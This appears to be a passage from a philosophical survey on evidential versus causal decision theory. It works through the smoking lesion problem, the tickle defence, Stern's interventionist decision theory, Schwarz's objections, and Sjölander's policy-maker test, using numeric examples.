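Suppose 100 of 1,000 babies have the condition, and all 100 are underweight. Of the other 900, 100 are underweight if their mothers abstain and 400 if their mothers smoke. The probability that an underweight baby has the condition is then 100/200, or 0.5, if the mothers abstain and 100/500, or 0.2, if they smoke. If the condition has a utility of −100 and the unpleasantness of smoking −10, and we ignore any other harm from smoking, the expected utility is −50 for intervening to abstain and −30 for intervening to smoke. Treating the choice as an intervention therefore no longer gives the causal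 verdict, which is to abstain, because smoking is unpleasant and cannot change the baby's genes.

Stern's solution is to treat the evidence as an intervention too. The woman should update on the supposition that something from outside makes the baby underweight, overriding both smoking and the genetic condition. That removes both arrows into low birthweight, so the probability of the condition is 0.1 whether or not she smokes. The expected utilities are now −20 for smoking and −10 for abstaining.

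The oracle told her that the baby will be underweight, but not that the cause has nothing to do with her choice, and Stern accepts that it would be unreasonable for her to believe that. Stern's defence is that a genuine choice must be evidentially independent of whatever the person already has evidence about, so possibilities in which her choice explains the evidence are irrelevant while she deliberates. Stern finds a precedent in Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that a person's present choices are, for that person, irrelevant to any past event. Stern extends this idea to future events that the person already knows about.

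Some causal decision theorists may be unwilling to give up ordinary conditioning on evidence, and Stern acknowledges that doing so could be the start of a new argument against their theory. The method also discards information that seems relevant. Suppose the woman were choosing whether to take a medicine that helps only babies with the condition and also affects birthweight. Learning that her baby will be underweight ought to raise her probability that the baby has the condition and make the medicine more attractive, but Stern's update would leave that probability at 0.1.

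Stern discusses an example from Nevin Climenhaga in which a burglar will break down the door of one house in a neighbourhood of 1,000, and a crystal ball shows a homeowner that their own front door will be down tomorrow. If the homeowner kicked it down now, the probability of a burglary would return to 1 in 1,000. According to causal decision theory, the homeowner shouldn't do this, because it would hurt their foot and have no influence on the burglar. Stern admits that it is less clear whether this is the right advice.

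## Whether a smoker's choice is an intervention

Evidentialists may be able to recommend smoking without mentioning interventions. A lesion has to affect behaviour somehow, and the obvious way is by making people want to smoke:

smoking ← desire ← lesion → cancer

Suppose 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers feel the desire, and people nearly always act on it. Of every 500 people who feel it, 400 are carriers, so the risk of cancer is 0.42. If the few who resist the desire are no less likely to be carriers, their risk is also 0.42. A person who has noticed the desire therefore learns nothing more about their risk from choosing to smoke. Conditioning on everything they know, they can expect −32 from smoking and −42 from abstaining, so they should smoke.

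Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because the desire acts like a telltale tickle. Ellery Eells generalised it. A rational person acts on their beliefs and desires, he argued, so a common cause can influence the act only through these, and a person who knows them has nothing more to learn from the act. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, works through the smoking case. If T is a full description of the person's beliefs and desires, the steps are

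P(smoking | T, lesion) = P(smoking | T, no lesion)

P(lesion | smoking, T) = P(lesion | T)

P(cancer | smoking, T) = P(cancer | T)

The first line is Eells's assumption that, among people with the same beliefs and desires, carriers are no more likely to smoke. The second follows because independence is symmetric, and the third because smoking has no effect on cancer.

### How far the desire-based defence reaches

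Eells's argument assumes that people come to know their beliefs and desires by deliberating. Brian Skyrms showed that deliberation might stop before they do. His model concerns Newcomb's problem, but it also applies to smoking. Someone who starts out undecided, and ignorant of their own motives, faces the original 0.24 difference in risk and so leans towards abstaining. As they grow more certain of what they will do, they learn about their motives and the difference shrinks. In Skyrms's model, it reaches zero only when they are certain. Before that, it reaches 0.10, where the added risk exactly offsets the pleasure of smoking, so neither option is better and deliberation stops.

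Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that a tie is no reason to stop deliberating. As long as the act is still evidence about the lesion, the person may have more to learn about their own motives. Any further learning reduces the difference to below 0.10, which makes smoking the better option.

The reply works for people who act with what Huttegger calls integrity, choosing based only on their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they endorse. David Lewis objected that decision theory should also advise people who fall short of this. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their desires are.

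A fairly small extra influence is enough to make conditioning favor abstaining, even for someone who knows about their desire. Suppose that among people who feel the desire, 90% of carriers smoke but only 60% of non-carriers do. Of the 500 people with the desire, 360 carriers and 60 non-carriers smoke, while 40 of each abstain. The risk of cancer is about 0.44 for the smokers and 0.30 for the abstainers, so conditioning gives about −34 for smoking and −30 for abstaining.

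Huttegger replies to Lewis that we should compare decision theories at their best, and that causal decision theory also makes heavy demands on people. Comparing theories this way is fair, but it doesn't help someone who has good reason to think the lesion affects them in ways they can't detect. Huttegger accepts that such a belief need not be irrational.

### A lesion that affects the decision rule

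The lesion might also influence which decision rule people follow. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, thinks this is absurd. According to Neal, Ahmed argues that a lesion that promotes smoking would also promote it among people who don't know that smoking is a sign of anything. The evidential and causal rules give these people the same advice, so the lesion must promote their smoking in some way other than by influencing which rule they follow.

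Neal accepts this for the population Ahmed has in mind, but describes another in which nobody is ignorant. Everyone there wants to smoke, and everyone once believed, wrongly, that smoking was correlated with cancer without causing it. Some smoked anyway and others abstained. Researchers later found that the correlation really existed, and a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke showed that smoking was harmless. Interviews revealed no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and abstainers. The remaining explanation is that the lesion causes cancer and also inclines people towards a rule that favours smoking. Neal admits that this story is implausible, but thinks the usual one is nearly as implausible.

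Eells dismissed this possibility for a different reason, arguing that a common cause would not change which rule a rational person follows. Neal replies that this assumes nobody makes mistakes about decision theory, and that the debate over Newcomb's problem shows that people have made them for decades.

If 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers in Neal's story follow the causal rule, and everyone else follows the evidential rule, the figures are the same as in the original problem. Agents have no special desire to notice, so conditioning gives −32 for smoking and −18 for abstaining. Neal would still smoke, and asks how an evidentialist who smokes in the desire version could justify abstaining in this one. The evidentialist can answer that smoking is further bad news in this version but not in the desire version. But Neal doubts that this is why smoking seems right in the desire version.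 People may be reasoning causally and adding the tickle defence afterwards.

Evidentialists could also apply the tickle defence to the rule itself. Someone who knows they follow the evidential rule belongs to a group in which only 20% have the lesion, so their risk is 0.18. If smoking would be no further evidence of the lesion within that group, they can expect −8 from smoking and −18 from abstaining, so by their own rule they should smoke. But if all evidentialists reasoned this way, they would all smoke, and the correlation would disappear. Neal's story therefore works only if people don't know which rule they follow, or don't use that knowledge.

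### Schwarz's two objections

So the tickle defence leaves some cases in which conditioning on the act counts against smoking. Meek and Glymour's proposal covers these cases too, provided the choice is an intervention. Schwarz objects that people who call a choice free usually mean that it is up to the person, whereas an intervention in the technical sense requires a cause of smoking that is independent of the other causes in the graph.

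There may be no such cause, as with the robot whose choice is fully determined. The same would be true of a smoker if the graph included the entire brain state behind the choice, the lesion were one of that state's causes, and the state fully determined the choice.

A defender could look for independence from the lesion further back, in the causes of the choice. Perhaps 20% of people would smoke with or without the lesion, 20% would abstain with or without it, and the other 60% would smoke only if they had it. This reproduces the original smoking rates. For the first two groups, something unrelated to the lesion determines whether they smoke, much as an intervention would. But a person who decides to smoke doesn't know which group they belong to. Of 500 smokers, 200 would have smoked anyway and 300 smoke because they have the lesion, so the risk is still 0.42.

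Schwarz's other objection applies when an independent cause exists but is the wrong kind. Random electrical fluctuations in the muscles might occasionally make someone's hand reach for a cigarette, whatever they had decided. Such a twitch is independent of the lesion, so it counts as an intervention, and the risk of cancer given a twitch is 0.30. But the person doesn't control the twitch, and their desires and beliefs don't affect it. The expected outcome when a twitch makes them smoke is therefore a poor guide to whether they should decide to smoke.

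Stern offers interventionists the reply that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices, and that a choice is genuine only if the other factors in the graph don't cause it. A person can be confident that the lesion is influencing them, and so that they are not really choosing. On this view, they should still decide what to do on the assumption that they are choosing.

This reply is consistent, but it strangely gives someone who is 99% sure that the lesion is shaping their decision advice meant for the 1% chance that it isn't. They will probably follow that advice when it doesn't apply. The reply also doesn't deal with the twitch, which is causally independent but isn't a choice. Interventionists still need to explain what makes an independent cause the person's own doing.

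### Uncertainty about the chances

Even if every choice is an intervention, a person's credences may still link it to things it doesn't affect. The causal Markov condition is plausible for objective probabilities, but Stern argues that it does not carry over to credences. In his example, two meteorologists forecast rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai, which have no causal connection. One gives each event a chance of 0.8 and the other gives each 0.4. You know that one of them is right about both, but have no idea which. If it rains in New Orleans, you should put more trust in the one who said 0.8, so your credence in bad air in Shanghai should rise from 0.6 to about 0.67.

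Schwarz turns the point into a case like the smoking lesion. A person divides their credence equally between two hypotheses about the chances:

| Hypothesis | Chance of intervening to smoke | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| H2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The intervention and cancer are independent under each hypothesis. The person's credence in cancer starts at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But intervening to smoke is much likelier under H1, so supposing that they do it raises their credence in H1 to

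(0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9

Their credence in cancer is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If they suppose instead that they intervene to abstain, it is 0.18. With the usual utilities, intervening to smoke is worth −72 and intervening to abstain −18. They would give up smoking because of a correlation they are certain has no causal basis, even though they condition on interventions, as Meek and Glymour proposed. This problem is more serious than the two objections about whether interventions are available, because it remains even if we grant that people always intervene.

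Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, repairs the proposal by adapting Lewis's version of causal decision theory. Each dependency hypothesis K is now a causal model, and an act x has the expected utility

Σ Cr(K) × Σ Cr(y | do(x), K) × U(x, y)

Here Cr stands for credence. The person works out the act's expected result under each model and averages these results using the credences they had in the models *before* supposing that they act. In the example, smoking is worth 0.5 × (10 − 90) + 0.5 × (10 − 10) = −40 and abstaining is worth −50. Smoking is again better by 10, because the evidence the act provides about the models no longer affects the calculation.

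Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, generalises this theory to people who are only partly confident that they are intervening. Such partial confidence is realistic. In the population with three groups, for example, someone who decided to smoke should be 40% confident that the lesion made no difference to their decision.

Much of the appeal of Meek and Glymour's proposal was the idea that people should do whatever makes good outcomes most probable, which the 2017 theory drops. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to recover this idea by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. One possible restriction, Chance Transparency, requires the person to be certain of their chance of choosing each option. A stronger one, Chance Indifference, requires all the options to have equal chances of being chosen.

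Either restriction, if the person takes it to hold, removes the problem in ordinary cases. If every hypothesis H gives the intervention the same chance c, then

Cr(intervention | cancer) = Σ Cr(H) × c × P(cancer | H) / Σ Cr(H) × P(cancer | H) = c

Cancer and the intervention are then probabilistically independent, so neither is evidence about the other. If the chance of intervening to smoke were 0.5 under both H1 and H2, supposing that it happened would leave the credence in cancer at 0.5.

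Chance Indifference is the only condition that helps with exotic evidence. In the birthweight case, if smoking and abstaining start with equal chances, learning that the baby will be underweight raises the chance of intervening to smoke to about 0.71, so the choice no longer counts as genuine.

Chance Indifference is hard to believe. It implies that a person trying to give up cigarettes who has a 90% chance of relapsing is not making a genuine choice, yet such people often want advice about that decision. Stern recognises that the restriction may be naive, and suggests that if it is false, interventionists may have found a new argument against the recommendations of causal decision theory.

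### Whether interventions are needed at all

A theory that averages over causal hypotheses may not need interventions. Schwarz points out that Stern's 2017 formula has two safeguards against misleading correlations, the fixed credences in the models and the do(x) inside each model, and argues that the first is enough. In the smoking lesion problem, the hypotheses are that the person has the lesion and that they don't. The lesion screens off smoking from cancer, so ordinary conditioning within each hypothesis, averaged over the two, gives −20 for smoking and −30 for abstaining without do(x). It no longer matters whether the person's choice is fully determined, or whether a muscle twitch counts as a choice. The resulting theory is roughly the causal decision theory that Lewis and Skyrms developed in the early 1980s, with causal models describing the hypotheses.

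After talking to Stern, Schwarz qualified this argument in *IDT again*. A standard causal model must satisfy the Minimality Condition, which means that no arrow can be removed without violating the causal Markov condition. If a model gives the lesion a probability of 1, the lesion no longer varies, so smoking and cancer can't vary with it. The arrows from the lesion are then unnecessary, and the model violates the Minimality Condition. To use only standard models, the person needs a single model in which the lesion has a probability of 0.5. Conditioning within that model gives 0.42 and 0.18 again, so the theory needs interventions after all, and both of Schwarz's objections return. Schwarz ended up even more doubtful about using causal models in decision theory.

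The difficulty seems to come from treating each hypothesis as a complete model with its own probabilities. A hypothesis could instead be the original graph plus a statement that the lesion is present, or that it is absent. The graph then keeps its arrows, and the averages stay the same. But the averages still use the lesion's earlier probability of 0.5, which evidentialists would replace with 0.8 for a smoker, so removing do(x) from the formula does not resolve the original disagreement.

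### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander looks for a way to test evidential and causal decision theory against each other. His model gives each person a decision theory and a set of beliefs about the population, and people who follow either of these two theories do whatever the theory and their beliefs recommend. If the lesion doesn't affect a person's theory or beliefs, it cannot influence what these people do, so it can affect smoking only if some people in the population follow neither theory. In Neal's story, by contrast, the lesion does affect which theory people follow.

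The test is to imagine a policy-maker who could make everyone follow the same theory, perhaps through education, and to ask how well people would do on average. Sjölander assumes that people who follow a theory have correct beliefs about the quantities it tells them to compare. Evidentialists compare the average utilities of actual smokers and abstainers, while causal decision theorists compare the averages that would result if everyone smoked and if everyone abstained. Sjölander also assumes that a theory affects people's utility only through what it leads them to do.

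Under the first assumption, everyone who follows the same one of these two theories makes the same choice, because they compare the same averages. If the second assumption also holds, causal decision theory does at least as well as any theory that makes everyone act alike, including evidential decision theory. This is because such a theory produces the average utility of everyone performing the act it picks, and causal decision theory picks the act for which this average is highest. In the smoking example, the policy-maker would get −20 by imposing causal decision theory and −30 by imposing evidential decision theory.

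Having everyone act alike isn't always best. Sjölander also proposes a "personal decision theory", on which each person does what would be best for them individually. Suppose 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% would be better off abstaining, and each person's better option is worth 1 and the other 0. Under causal decision theory, everyone smokes and the average is 0.7. Under personal decision theory, the average is 1 if people know which option is better for them. When smoking is harmless and everyone enjoys it, both theories recommend smoking.

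The test can also favour evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, the theory a person follows may influence the prediction, which violates the second assumption. If one box holds $1,000 and the other may hold $1 million, evidential decision theory does better when imposing it rather than causal decision theory raises the chance that the million is there by more than 0.1 percentage points.

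An evidentialist could still object to the first assumption, that evidentialists rely on the correlation between smoking and cancer in the existing population, where some people follow neither theory. But if they knew that a policy-maker had made them all evidentialists, they would have reason to think that the lesion no longer affected whether they smoked. If they also conditioned on that, they would smoke and average −20, the same as causal decision theorists.

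Evidentialists might also object that the test is causal from the start, since it measures the effects of imposing a theory, and they would rather compare how well people who already follow each theory do. Both measures give the same result as long as the lesion doesn't affect which theory people follow. Carriers are then equally common among the followers of both theories, so if evidentialists abstain and causal decision theorists smoke, the evidentialists average −30 and the causal decision theorists −20. Evidentialists who use this measure would have to admit that causal decision theory does better.

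In Neal's version, the two tests rank the theories differently. With the same 80% and 20% rates, followers of causal decision theory average −32, because most of them have the lesion, and followers of evidential decision theory average −18. Imposing each theory on everyone would still give −20 for causal and −30 for evidential. An evidentialist can reject the policy-maker's test here on the same grounds as they reject do(x), because the test ignores what following a theory indicates about the follower.
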